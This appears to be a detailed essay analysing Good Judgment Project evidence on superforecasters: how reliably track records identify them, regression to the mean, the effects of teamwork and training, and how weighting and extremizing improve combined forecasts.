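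Discussion among superforecasters can't be the main source of their advantage. The elite market beat the ordinary market by 20%, nearly the same margin as in the polls, even though everyone in it traded alone and 100 of its 122 traders were newly promoted and so had not spent the previous season in an elite team. Experience, workshops and motivation might still account for some of the advantage.

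Frequent updating can't explain all of the superforecasters' lead either, because they were ahead before they had much time to revise. In the second season, the forecasts they made in the first week of a question had an average Brier score of 0.25, according to Mellers and colleagues, compared with 0.38 for members of ordinary teams without training and 0.40 for those with it.

No group in the experiment received selection alone, so a manager who plans only to pick people with good scores has less reason to expect a 21% improvement than one who can copy the whole arrangement. A manager who can copy all of it may not care which part caused the improvement.

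### A crowd without its best members

GJP had taken the best forecasters out of the sub-elite crowd, so the experiment compares the elite with everyone else. An organisation that already has a crowd instead needs to know whether its elite would beat the whole crowd, including the elite.

Two less formal comparisons suggest that the difference would be small. Both come from Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of GJP and sells superforecasters' predictions. *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, by company employees Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, describes a check on the fourth season by the company's chief data scientist at the time, who compared the elite market with an algorithm that combined the forecasts of all GJP's poll participants, including superforecasters, and found no statistically significant difference. The company's web page on the second season,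 reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The First Championship Season*, reports that the median of the superforecasters' predictions was almost indistinguishable from the output of GJP's best algorithm, which used forecasts from the same people plus 1,200 others.

If these comparisons are right, including ordinary forecasters made little difference to accuracy when a good algorithm combined their forecasts with the elite's. The main reason to drop them would then be cost. A simple average would have given a few dozen elite forecasters much less influence among hundreds of others, so the case for dropping the others would be stronger.

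The kind of question also limits how far the result generalises. The 136 questions were about geopolitics, economics and public health, and the organisers wrote them to resolve clearly in the near future. Atanasov and colleagues say elite crowds still need testing on long-term trends and rare events. A track record on three-month questions might be a poor guide to performance on either.

### The claim of 35% to 72%

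Supporters of superforecasting often cite a larger margin. They claim that superforecasters beat every rival research team in ACE by 35% to 72%, a range that comes from the same Good Judgment web page. It refers to the second season, when GJP put 60 superforecasters into five teams of 12. The company compared the accuracy of the simple median of their forecasts with that of each rival team.

Tetlock and colleagues support the general claim and add that the superforecasters' averaged forecasts beat the accuracy goals IARPA had set for the fourth year. The exact range is harder to check, because the company refers readers to the 2014 article by Mellers and colleagues, which gives no scores for the rival teams.

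Accounts also differ on who achieved the margin. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler attribute the same 35% to 72% margin to "GJ" in general, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a statement that GJP as a whole beat its university competitors by 30% to 70%. Both versions could be roughly true, since the superforecasters' median and GJP's best algorithm performed almost equally well that season.

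Whichever version is right, the range doesn't measure the advantage of a small elite over a large crowd, because the rival teams differed from GJP in many other ways. The 21% from the fourth season is a much better estimate, because the elite and the crowd used the same systems in the same project.

### Hanson's objection

Atanasov and colleagues advise managers to use smaller, elite crowds. They add that a small group is less likely to leak confidential information. They cite Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who said the company stopped one of its prediction markets because the questions it most wanted to ask were so sensitive that anyone who saw the market might have counted as an insider under securities law.

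The economist Robin Hanson accepts the finding but not all of the advice. He designed the type of automated market maker that GJP used in its fourth season, and belonged to a rival team in ACE. In *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, published on Overcoming Bias, he agrees that an elite makes sense for a manager who can ask 1,300 people about 150 questions over several years and who trusts a subordinate to pick the best forecasters. He is more interested in markets as public institutions, which might one day help settle disputes in law, science or government policy. People in those fields distrust one another's motives, and whoever picks the elite has a lot of power.

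Hanson uses the stock market to illustrate the problem with restricting trading to an elite. If the GJP result carries over, letting only the top 2% of contestants in a trading competition speculate would make share prices more accurate. But successful speculators make most of their profits from less skilled ones, so without a subsidy the elite would have less to gain from trading. Contestants might also cheat by buying winning trades from someone else. Hanson's largest worry is that the body certifying the elite would come under pressure to favour some groups and exclude outsiders. For now, Hanson would let as many people as possible trade in public markets, but is more open to restricting trading to an elite in markets run for a private owner.

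This objection is about who controls the selection, not the accuracy figures. It is weaker when organizers select forecasters by a published score, as GJP did with its leaderboards, but someone still has to choose the questions, the scoring rule and the cutoff.

A commenter on Hanson's post raises a conflict of interest. Mellers and Tetlock, two of the paper's four authors, founded Good Judgment Inc., which profits from the reputation of superforecasters, yet the paper declares no competing interests. Because the GJP data are public, outsiders can recalculate the scores, which reduces the problem.

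## Selecting forecasters by track record

GJP promoted people on one season's results, which reflect both skill and luck. A forecaster who leans towards "no" will do well in a year when few of the events asked about happen. One who says 90% will score badly if the event narrowly fails to happen, even if 90% was the right probability given the information available at the time. Track records help in choosing a panel only if the top forecasters tend to stay near the top on new questions.

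### How well rankings hold up

Researchers measure this with test–retest reliability, the correlation between people's results on one occasion and their results on another. If each score is a fixed skill plus fresh luck, the correlation equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill. Atanasov and colleagues calculated it for ordinary GJP forecasters who spent two consecutive seasons in the same system, using their percentile ranks:

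| | Seasons 2 to 3 | Seasons 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | 0.37 (412 people) | 0.44 (244 people) |
| Markets | 0.25 (237 people) | 0.18 (508 people) |

By this measure, luck and other passing influences made up about 60% of the variation in poll rankings and 80% in market rankings. The difference between polls and markets was not statistically significant in the first pair of seasons (p = 0.10) but was in the second (p < 0.001). The researchers had expected market rankings to be less reliable. One question out of a hundred can change a forecaster's average Brier score by at most 0.02, but a trader can win or lose a large part of a season's money on a single bet.

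Traders who became superforecasters nevertheless did about as well as other new superforecasters. In the third season, GJP put all its superforecasters into polling teams, where newcomers from the markets had an average score of about 0.191 and newcomers from solo polls 0.196. But only 21 of the newcomers had qualified as traders, too few to detect a modest difference.

### Regression to the mean

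Suppose 1,000 forecasters have normally distributed scores and the correlation between seasons is 0.4. The 20 people in the top 2% score at least 2.05 standard deviations above the mean in the first season, and they average 2.42. The best prediction of their lead in the second season is 0.4 times their lead in the first, so the group should average 0.4 × 2.42 = 0.97. That is still better than about 83% of the crowd, but the lead is 60% smaller, and only two or three of the 20 would finish in the top 2% again. Their lead shrinks because they had more than their share of good luck in the first season and can expect only average luck in the second, not because they became worse forecasters.

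At the markets' correlation of about 0.2, the same group would average only 0.48.

The correlations in the table leave out the elite forecasters in the example, because Atanasov and colleagues excluded anyone who reached elite status, changed systems or dropped out. Cutting off one end of a range of scores usually lowers a correlation, but losing the top 2% lowers it only slightly. With normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.42 among everyone would appear as 0.40 among the remaining 98%, and the elite's expected lead would be 1.02 instead of 0.97. If most of the dropouts were poor forecasters, their absence would have lowered the correlation further. Including the elite would have mixed lasting skill with the effects of promotion, because GJP treated them differently after promoting them.

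Rankings are much steadier when both sets of questions come from the same period. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, took 515 GJP forecasters who worked alone and randomly split each person's questions in two. Accuracy on the two halves, with about 21 questions in each, correlated at 0.74. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliability changes with the number of questions, implies a reliability of about 0.57 with 10 questions, 0.85 with 43 and 0.93 with 100.

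A few dozen questions are enough to remove most of the luck in which questions a person happened to answer, but not the effect of things that change between seasons, such as how much time people have for forecasting. Someone who leans towards "no" also benefits in both halves of a quiet year, which looks like skill until events pick up. GJP's leaderboards probably lowered the season-to-season figures too, because they gave people an average score for every question they skipped, which pushed everyone towards the middle. For an organisation that can run only one more round of testing, fifty questions next year are probably more useful than fifty extra questions now.

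### Superforecasters lost little of their lead

Mellers and her co-authors report that GJP's superforecasters defied regression to the mean two years in a row and stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions on many topics. By the arithmetic above, they should have fallen back sharply. According to AI Impacts, roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which it interprets as staying in the top 2%.

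The 70% figure is surprisingly high. With a correlation of 0.4, about 12% of the top 2% would stay there, and with 0.74, about a third would. Reaching 70% would take a correlation of around 0.95, which stable skill alone is unlikely to produce. Either promotion itself made people better, or the 70% refers to something looser than a place in the top 2%. The second explanation is quite possible, because superforecasters did not have to requalify each season.

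The third season gives clearer evidence that promotion helped. Superforecasters returning to the elite teams scored about 0.171, 13% better than those who had just joined from solo polls. Both groups had qualified under the same 2% rule, so stricter selection can't explain the gap. A year of practice among other superforecasters or the departure of weaker members might. Mellers and her co-authors likewise credit motivation and a richer environment as well as ability.

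The only claim about a longer period comes from Good Judgment, which has an interest in the result. Its paper *Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) compares the company's superforecasters with users of its public site. The users' average error 30 days before a question resolved was larger than the superforecasters' error at any point up to 300 days before. Users of a free website may put in less effort, which could explain some of the difference.

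### Manheim's doubts

David Manheim, a superforecaster since the project began, thinks effort explains much of superforecasters' success. In the LessWrong discussion *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?*, Manheim agrees that the same people came out ahead several years running, and that even their order within the group was more stable than chance. But in Manheim's view, the biggest difference between them and everyone else was that they updated often and were willing to change their minds. Manheim attributes the rest to intelligence, time, and looking for ways to improve, which predict success at almost anything. Manheim compares forecasting to an online game where getting near the top takes some ability, but the winners are those willing to spend far more than everyone else.

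Some of the winners' habits were almost clerical. Manheim recalls superforecasters updating a forecast after the event had happened, or failed to happen, but a couple of days before the question closed, which noticeably improved their time-weighted scores. Many of the poor performers had stopped forecasting and left their old forecasts in place. Other habits took more thought, such as checking whether estimates for different periods were consistent. A superforecaster who gave an event some chance of happening within four months might ask whether the chance within one month was about a quarter as high. Identical intuitive estimates for both periods indicated a mistake.

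The data partly support Manheim. *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people, traces accuracy to intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teamwork, how long people deliberated and how often they updated their forecasts. AI Impacts reports that a model combining these factors has a multiple correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so they account for about 41% of the variation. Some of the rest is luck, which no model could predict. If reliability in that sample was around 0.8, the model accounts for about half of the predictable variation.

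The other half could be unmeasured talent, or effort that the researchers measured badly. Effort after the first forecast does not fully explain the superforecasters' lead, because they were already well ahead in a question's first week.

The disagreement matters less for hiring forecasters than it seems, because Manheim still recommends relying on superforecasters for as long as they keep up the work. But a title earned through effort can become outdated, so a manager should check that its holders are still updating their forecasts. Paying people to update is a poor substitute. Manheim warns that they would then update for the money, and updating could stop being a sign of accuracy.

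### Spotting talent sooner

Selectors can't always wait for a full season of scored questions, because some tournaments ask about events decades away and some organisations need a panel next month. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared other ways to select forecasters in the same GJP data. The signs of the correlations below are set so that a positive number means better accuracy. Measures that come from the forecasts themselves were calculated on half of the questions and correlated with accuracy on the other half.

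| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
| Agreement with the crowd, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Agreement with the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Making small updates | 0.45 |
| Making frequent updates | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Open-mindedness questionnaire | 0.10 |
| Rating oneself an expert | 0.00 |
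| Having an advanced degree | −0.01 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | −0.13 |
| Answering many questions | −0.25 |

People's behaviour helps identify good forecasters, but their descriptions of themselves are nearly useless. Someone who moves from 60% to 65% to 72% as news comes in is likely to be a better forecaster than someone who jumps from 30% to 80% and back, whatever either writes on a questionnaire about open-mindedness.

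Agreement with the crowd is the best measure that doesn't require waiting for outcomes. The organiser replaces the outcome in the Brier formula with the crowd's combined forecast. If the crowd says 80% and a forecaster says 70%, the score is 2 × (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.02. This works because the combined forecast is usually more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, so forecasters close to it are more likely to be accurate. In one test that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, researchers scored pairs of forecasters this way on 30 questions, and the one closer to the crowd was later the more accurate about 65% of the time. Organisers can also ask people to predict what other forecasters will say, and Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test* describes such methods as almost as effective as scoring against real outcomes.

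A panel chosen for agreement with the crowd will tend to share the crowd's mistakes, and a small panel beats a large crowd only if it has less shared error. Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that this method may miss accurate people with unusual views. They think it may be most useful for finding a few people who can match a larger crowd's accuracy, which would save money without improving the forecast. An earlier study they cite found the method slightly better at identifying bad forecasters than good ones. Favoring people whose first forecasts are further from 50% may partly help. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's own regression, these people tended to be more accurate than others equally close to the crowd.

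Another measure, the contribution score, accounts for shared error by measuring how much worse the crowd's forecast becomes when one person is removed. Suppose 20 people have equally good individual records, but 19 give the same forecast and the twentieth gives a different one. Removing one of the 19 changes the crowd's forecast very little, while removing the twentieth may lose information that nobody else had. Like Brier scores, contribution scores can only be calculated once outcomes are known.

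Tests can help select forecasters before anyone has made a forecast. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy over two seasons of a later geopolitical tournament. If intelligence correlates with accuracy at 0.27, as it did in GJP, the top 2% of test-takers would be about 0.65 standard deviations more accurate than average. That is roughly two-thirds of the 0.97 expected from selecting on a season's record, and the tests take only an evening. The benefit may be larger in a more varied pool, because GJP admitted only graduates, and a narrower range of ability lowers the correlation. Free tests predicted accuracy as well as a set that included commercial ones.

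*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) presents tests that adapt to the person taking them, since one task may be good at screening out people with no aptitude and another at separating the very best. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Mark Himmelstein's team) presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. Accuracy on half of the GJP questions explained 55% of the variance on the other half (0.74 squared). The two figures come from different people and questions, so they don't yet show that an hour of testing beats twenty scored forecasts. But if the result holds up in other groups, GJP's long search will be much harder to justify.

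### Where to draw the line, and what the search costs

GJP gave the name "superforecasters" to its top 2% of forecasters, an arbitrary cutoff. The blogger Scott Alexander objected on Slate Star Codex to the idea that Tetlock had discovered that 2% of people are superforecasters. Ability presumably declines gradually down the ranking, as it does from professional basketball players to good amateurs.

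Choosing the cutoff therefore involves a trade-off between quality and cost. The table below assumes that scores are normally distributed, that the correlation is 0.4, and that every candidate earns GJP's $250 gift card.

| Cutoff | Average lead when chosen | Expected lead next season | Gift cards per person chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.07 | $25,000 |
| Top 2% | 2.42 | 0.97 | $12,500 |
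| Top 5% | 2.06 | 0.83 | $5,000 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.70 | $2,500 |

Loosening the cutoff from the top 2% to the top 5% lowers expected accuracy by 0.14 standard deviations and selects two and a half times as many people from the same crowd. Atanasov and colleagues also think the looser cutoff would be unlikely to do much harm. They cite the reliability of the rankings, but unreliable rankings would also support a looser cutoff, because a stricter one improves accuracy less when the rankings are noisier.

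The size of the candidate pool also limits how selective organizers can be. Atanasov and colleagues suggest having at least five to ten forecasters available for each question, and consider 20 very active ones enough for 100 questions over nine months. Those 20 would be the top 1% of a crowd of 2,000, but the top 10% of a company's 200 volunteers.

Selection required many hours of work as well as gift cards. GJP's volunteers spent about three hours each on tests and training before their first forecast, or 3,000 hours for every thousand people, and staff had to write and resolve more than a hundred questions a season. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) puts the number of forecasters recruited for the whole IARPA tournament at more than 25,000. However, the crowd produces usable forecasts during the search, which offsets much of the expense for an organisation that needs forecasts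 anyway.

### Whether skill carries over to other questions

A forecaster's record in geopolitics would be more useful if it also predicted accuracy in other fields. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite correlations from Tetlock's earlier study of political experts. Experts' calibration inside their specialty correlated at 0.39 with their calibration outside it, and the correlation for discrimination was 0.31. Between short-range and long-range forecasts, the correlations were 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. Skill therefore seems to carry over partly between subjects and time horizons, about as much as it does from one season to the next.

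In at least one tournament, CSET Foretell, another team outperformed the official "top forecaster" team. Its relative Brier score was four times better, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. One of the review's authors was on that team, and a single result between two teams could easily be luck.

Better evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of its 172 questions that have known outcomes. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of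 the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

On these questions, forecasters with strong track records did about as well as experts in the subject. That is an achievement for people working outside their field, but it gives a manager no reason to prefer them to experts. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two crude formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and such formulas do well on these.

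The even result hides large differences between subjects. These are the probabilities each group gave to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

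Both groups were badly wrong, and the superforecasters were worse. On climate technology they were closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. In both fields the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did, which helped them on hydrogen and hurt them on AI. Expecting little to change may be a good habit for three-month questions about treaties and presidents, and GJP's scoring would have rewarded it. In a field that is changing fast, a whole panel with that habit will be wrong in the same direction. (The four AI outcomes are also closely related, so they amount to less than four separate tests.)

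The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The organisers had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose estimates of long-term danger to trust, but choosing the most accurate forecasters would not have settled the disagreement about those risks.

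## What working in teams adds

A manager who sets up an elite team makes three separate decisions: whom to admit, whether members talk, and how to combine their forecasts. For example, the elite forecasters in GJP's elite market worked alone, while its ordinary teams had plenty of discussion but no elite members.

The effect of teamwork is easy to overstate because discussion can improve forecasters' individual scores without improving on the average of their separate forecasts. The two forecasters who gave 40% and 10% to an event that did not happen had an average score of 0.17. If they had talked first and both settled on 25%, each would have scored 0.125, an improvement of about a quarter. But the average of their forecasts was already 25%, so the combined forecast would have been no better. Discussion improves the combined forecast only if it moves the average in the right direction,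 for example because one forecaster finds a news report that brings both down to 5%. It can also make the combined forecast worse. If the 40% forecaster had persuaded the other to forecast 40% too, the combined score would have worsened from 0.125 to 0.32.

### How GJP's teams worked

GJP's teams had up to 25 members in the first season and at most 15 in the second. The elite teams of the fourth season had 12 to 16. Members communicated through an online forum, mostly under usernames, but each made their own forecast. The teams had no appointed leader. A superforecaster told AI Impacts in an interview that elite forums commonly appointed a "red team" to argue against the apparent consensus.

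A team's score on a question was the median of its members' scores. Mellers and colleagues explain that GJP used the median rather than the mean to encourage harmony. If twelve members score 0.10 and the thirteenth scores 1.62, the mean is 0.22 but the median is still 0.10, so nobody has much reason to resent the thirteenth. The median also gives strong members a reason to help those in the middle, because the team gains nothing when its best forecaster gets better. Members could also see one another's scores on each question, so they knew whose judgment had been good.

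GJP taught team members how to explain their forecasts, criticise constructively and keep high standards of evidence. Groups without this coaching might do worse.

### The randomized experiments

In the first season, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine polling conditions, which combined three training options with three ways of working. People received no training, scenario training (imagining more possible futures and using decision trees) or probability training (starting from how often similar events happen and averaging several estimates). Each course took about 45 minutes. People then worked alone, alone but able to see the distribution of others' forecasts, or in a team.

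In the second season, forecasters worked either alone or in teams, and either with or without probability training. Each of the four combinations had slightly more than 200 people. Most participants had also taken part in the first season. Some in the untrained group had received scenario training that year, which probably made training look less useful than it was.

These are the average individual Brier scores for the second season, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

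| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training and teamwork each improved accuracy in both seasons. In the second season, teamwork improved it by about 0.5 standard deviations and training by about 0.3, based on effect sizes converted from the test results. Mellers and colleagues treated teammates' scores as independent in these tests, which overstates the certainty. But even if teammates' scores correlated at 0.3, the effect of teamwork would be more than four standard errors from zero.

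Ordinary teams' lead over people working alone grew from about 11% in the first week to 36% in the last, as one would expect if teammates were sharing news as it arrived. Team members made only slightly more forecasts per question (1.6 against 1.4), and their lead remained after the researchers controlled for the timing and number of forecasts, so frequent updating doesn't explain it.

Results from the first season suggest that people can get part of this benefit without conversation. Seeing the distribution of other people's forecasts improved accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation, and working in a team improved it by about another third. Among people with probability training, last-week scores were 0.29 for those working alone, 0.23 for those who saw others' forecasts and 0.19 for team members. Moore and colleagues say that people forecast poorly after seeing the consensus,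 which fits these figures only if those people are being compared with teams.

GJP filled its elite teams with the five best performers from each of the first season's twelve conditions, including the markets, rather than assigning forecasters at random. The elite teams' last-week score of 0.07, against 0.16 for ordinary teams, therefore reflects both who was on the teams and everything GJP did for them.

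### How much of the benefit survives averaging

These are all individual scores, and averaging the forecasts might have produced part of the improvement anyway. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to estimate how much. Suppose the question is whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased. Someone who has seen the first toss has information. Someone who has seen an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first has noise, because their forecasts vary in a way unrelated to the outcome.

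Satopää and colleagues fitted a statistical model of these three components to GJP forecasts made 30 days before questions resolved. The table shows how much each component lowered the expected Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score:

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
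| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Elite teams against trained ordinary teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Only the last comparison lacked random assignment. Its figure for bias is also uncertain, since the model gives a 73% probability that the elite teams were less biased than the ordinary ones.

In a companion study of aggregation, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. An organisation that averages its forecasts therefore already gets much of what teamwork provides in the right-hand column. The other two columns are harder to replace, and for teamwork they add up to about 6% for untrained people and 10% for trained ones. (This is a rough guide, because noise that teammates share would survive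 averaging.)

AI Impacts quotes Tetlock as saying that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals on average, but that teams of ordinary forecasters beat "the wisdom of the crowd" by only about 10%. If the second figure compares combined forecasts, as the phrase suggests, averaging everyone's forecasts removed more than half of the teams' advantage.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment in which GJP randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets, solo polls or team polls and had them forecast 261 events. Team polls combined by a statistical algorithm were the most accurate, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*. Teamwork therefore seems to have improved ordinary forecasters' combined forecasts as well as their individual ones.

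### How discussion can make a group worse

Discussion brings in evidence and catches mistakes, but it can also spread them. Suppose twelve judges each have an error variance of 0.6 and their errors correlate at 0.3. Their average then has an expected squared error of 0.215. If discussion lowers each judge's variance to 0.5 but raises the correlation to 0.5, the expected squared error of the average rises to 0.271. A leaderboard of individual scores would show every member improving even though the panel's average had become less accurate.

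Psychologists had good reason to expect problems with teams. Mellers and colleagues list known failures of groups, such as members letting others do the work, or discussing what everyone already knows and never mentioning what only one of them knows. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) cites a review that found groups were more prone to biases than individuals in most experiments. GJP's teams avoided some of the usual causes of these problems because they had no boss to please and did not have to agree.

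Trained teams did not always do better. On the question about a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea, their average Brier score was 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Those scores correspond to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. The question was settled when a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, which surprised everyone. Given what people knew at the time, 15% may have been a better estimate than 19%, so it would be a mistake to blame groupthink for the teams' worse score.

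GJP also ran many teams and gave them a reason not to share information with rivals, so if discussion led one team to a mistake, the other teams' forecasts could still offset it in the combined forecast. An organisation with 25 forecasters could get some of the same protection by splitting them into two groups that don't talk to each other.

### What the better teams did

Horowitz and colleagues studied the comments that forecasters wrote to explain their predictions in the second and third seasons, using data from 982 people. Members of elite teams commented more often than others, wrote longer first comments, and kept the discussion going afterward. Untrained teams commented about as rarely as people working alone, whose comments only the researchers could read. Trained teams commented more, and since GJP assigned training at random, the training probably caused some of the extra discussion.

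The researchers also measured how far one person dominated each discussion. In elite teams, the most prolific member typically posted three to six times as many comments as the average member. In about half of the ordinary teams' discussions, the most prolific member posted at least eight times the average, which in a team of 13 is more than 60% of all comments. However, this measure partly reflects how little a team talks. If only one member of a 13-person team comments, that member has posted 13 times the average, even if nobody felt shut out.

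Teams in which more members commented were more accurate, up to about 40% of the team taking part. Beyond that, the relationship flattened out when the researchers controlled for training and elite status. Individual team members who commented more were also more accurate, but the link was modest. In Mellers and colleagues' data, the number of comments correlated with accuracy at 0.19 in the first season and 0.22 in the second, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation in accuracy.

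Horowitz and colleagues then used software to sort the words in the comments into 45 topics, each a group of words that tend to occur together. Among elite forecasters, comments that combined discussion of teammates' work with the commenter's own analysis were associated with more accurate forecasts. The association was statistically significant at the 5% level for one analysis topic but not for another, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

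None of this shows that commenting makes people accurate, because someone who spends an hour researching a question will probably both forecast it well and have more to say about it. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on communication is observational.

### Does the elite need to talk?

Comparing people who only just qualified for an elite team with people who only just missed it partly separates the effect of selection from the effect of what came after. The two groups had nearly the same first-season scores, but only those who qualified were invited. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that an invitation improved second-season accuracy by 0.265 standard deviations of the scores on a question (standard error 0.035). They kept people who declined in the invited group so that the keenness of those who accepted would not distort the result.

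This is good evidence that something about elite status helped, but it may not have been discussion among teammates. Elite forecasters also got a flattering title and better teammates, and every elite team received training that many of those who just missed the cutoff did not. The estimate also relies on a model that predicts second-season accuracy from first-season accuracy, fitted to people well away from the cutoff as well as those close to it.

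Results from the fourth season's elite market suggest that conversation added little to the elite's combined forecast. Members of that market traded alone, yet Atanasov and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the market and the elite teams. The teams led by 0.017, mostly because market prices were too close to 50%. Elite membership made more than twice as large a difference in both systems.

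So the teams' success seems to have come mostly from who was in them. But returning superforecasters chose between the teams and the market, and traders in the market could see the price, which told them roughly what everyone else thought. In the first season, that kind of information provided about half the benefit of being in a team. The tie between the teams and the market is therefore better evidence that elite forecasters can do without discussion than that they can do without seeing one another's judgments.

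A cleaner experiment would randomly assign everyone who qualified as a superforecaster to work alone in a poll, to see one another's forecasts without talking, or to join a team. All of them would get the same title, training and pay. Ordinary forecasters would work in the same three ways. Comparing elite and ordinary forecasters who worked alone would show how much elite membership adds to accuracy, and comparing elite teams with superforecasters who worked alone would show how much teamwork adds. The organisers would combine every group's forecasts using both a simple average and a full algorithm, to show how much the results depend on the method.

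Such an experiment would have to be large. If scores varied as much between questions as they did in the fourth season, organisers would need more than 700 questions, or about five GJP seasons, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.017. They would also need many teams, so that a single well-run or badly run team could not decide the result.

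## Weighting and extremizing when forecasts are combined

A simple average gives a careless volunteer's three-month-old forecast the same weight as the best forecaster's estimate from this morning. A better formula can provide some of the benefit of selecting better forecasters, so any comparison between an elite and a crowd depends on how each group's forecasts are combined. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, the simple mean of GJP's poll forecasts was less accurate than its prediction market, but team polls beat the market once an algorithm had weighted and adjusted them.

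### GJP's algorithm step by step

Atanasov and colleagues describe the version of the algorithm that GJP used in the fourth season. For each question, the algorithm first dropped old forecasts, keeping the most recent 20% from ordinary teams and the most recent 73% from elite teams. The elite share was presumably higher because elite forecasters updated more often, so fewer of their forecasts were stale.

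It then weighted the remaining forecasts, mainly by each person's past Brier scores. People also got more weight if they updated often, spent more time on the platform, or did well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, but these factors mattered less. The most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one in the ordinary teams and 13 times as much in the elite teams. In a group of 100 where everyone else had the median weight, a forecaster with 16 times that weight would supply 14% of the average instead of 1%.

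Finally, the algorithm took the weighted average, p, and extremized it:

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

If a is 1, nothing changes. Values above 1 push the forecast away from 50%, and values below 1 pull it back. GJP used 1.5 for the ordinary teams and 1.32 for the elite. With an average of 70% and a = 1.5, the top of the fraction is 0.7^1.5 = 0.586, the other term is 0.3^1.5 = 0.164, and the result is 0.586/0.750, or 78%. With a = 1.32 it is 75%. (The formula amounts to raising the odds to the power a. Odds of 7 to 3 are 2.33, and 2.33^1.5 is 3.56, or 78%.)

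| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, not extremized | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 75%, a = 1.32 | 0.12 | 1.14 |
| 78%, a = 1.5 | 0.10 | 1.22 |

Moving a forecast from 70% to 78% improves the score by 0.08 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.24 if it doesn't. The change improves the average score only if events the group puts at 70% happen more than about 74% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts.

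GJP also tried averaging the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities. It made almost no difference for the elite teams, which scored 0.157 instead of 0.156.

### Why averages are too timid

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why events tend to happen more often than a group's average forecast suggests when that average is above 50%, and less often when it is below.

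One reason an average forecast can be too close to 50% is that errors near the ends of the probability scale are lopsided. Suppose the evidence justifies 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. One forecaster says 90%, another overestimates the odds fivefold and says 98%, and a third underestimates them fivefold and says 64%. Their average is 84%, because the forecaster who erred upwards could be off by at most ten percentage points.

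The median of these three forecasts is still 90%, so if noise were the only reason to extremize, medians wouldn't need it. Baron and colleagues were puzzled to find that they did. Their explanation is that each forecaster has only part of the available information and sensibly allows for the rest. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises the odds to 3 to 2. Each correctly says 60%. Someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds, getting 1.5³ = 3.4 to 1, or 77%, but the average of the three forecasts is still 60%. If all three had found the same piece of evidence, however, 60% would be right and extremizing it would be an error.

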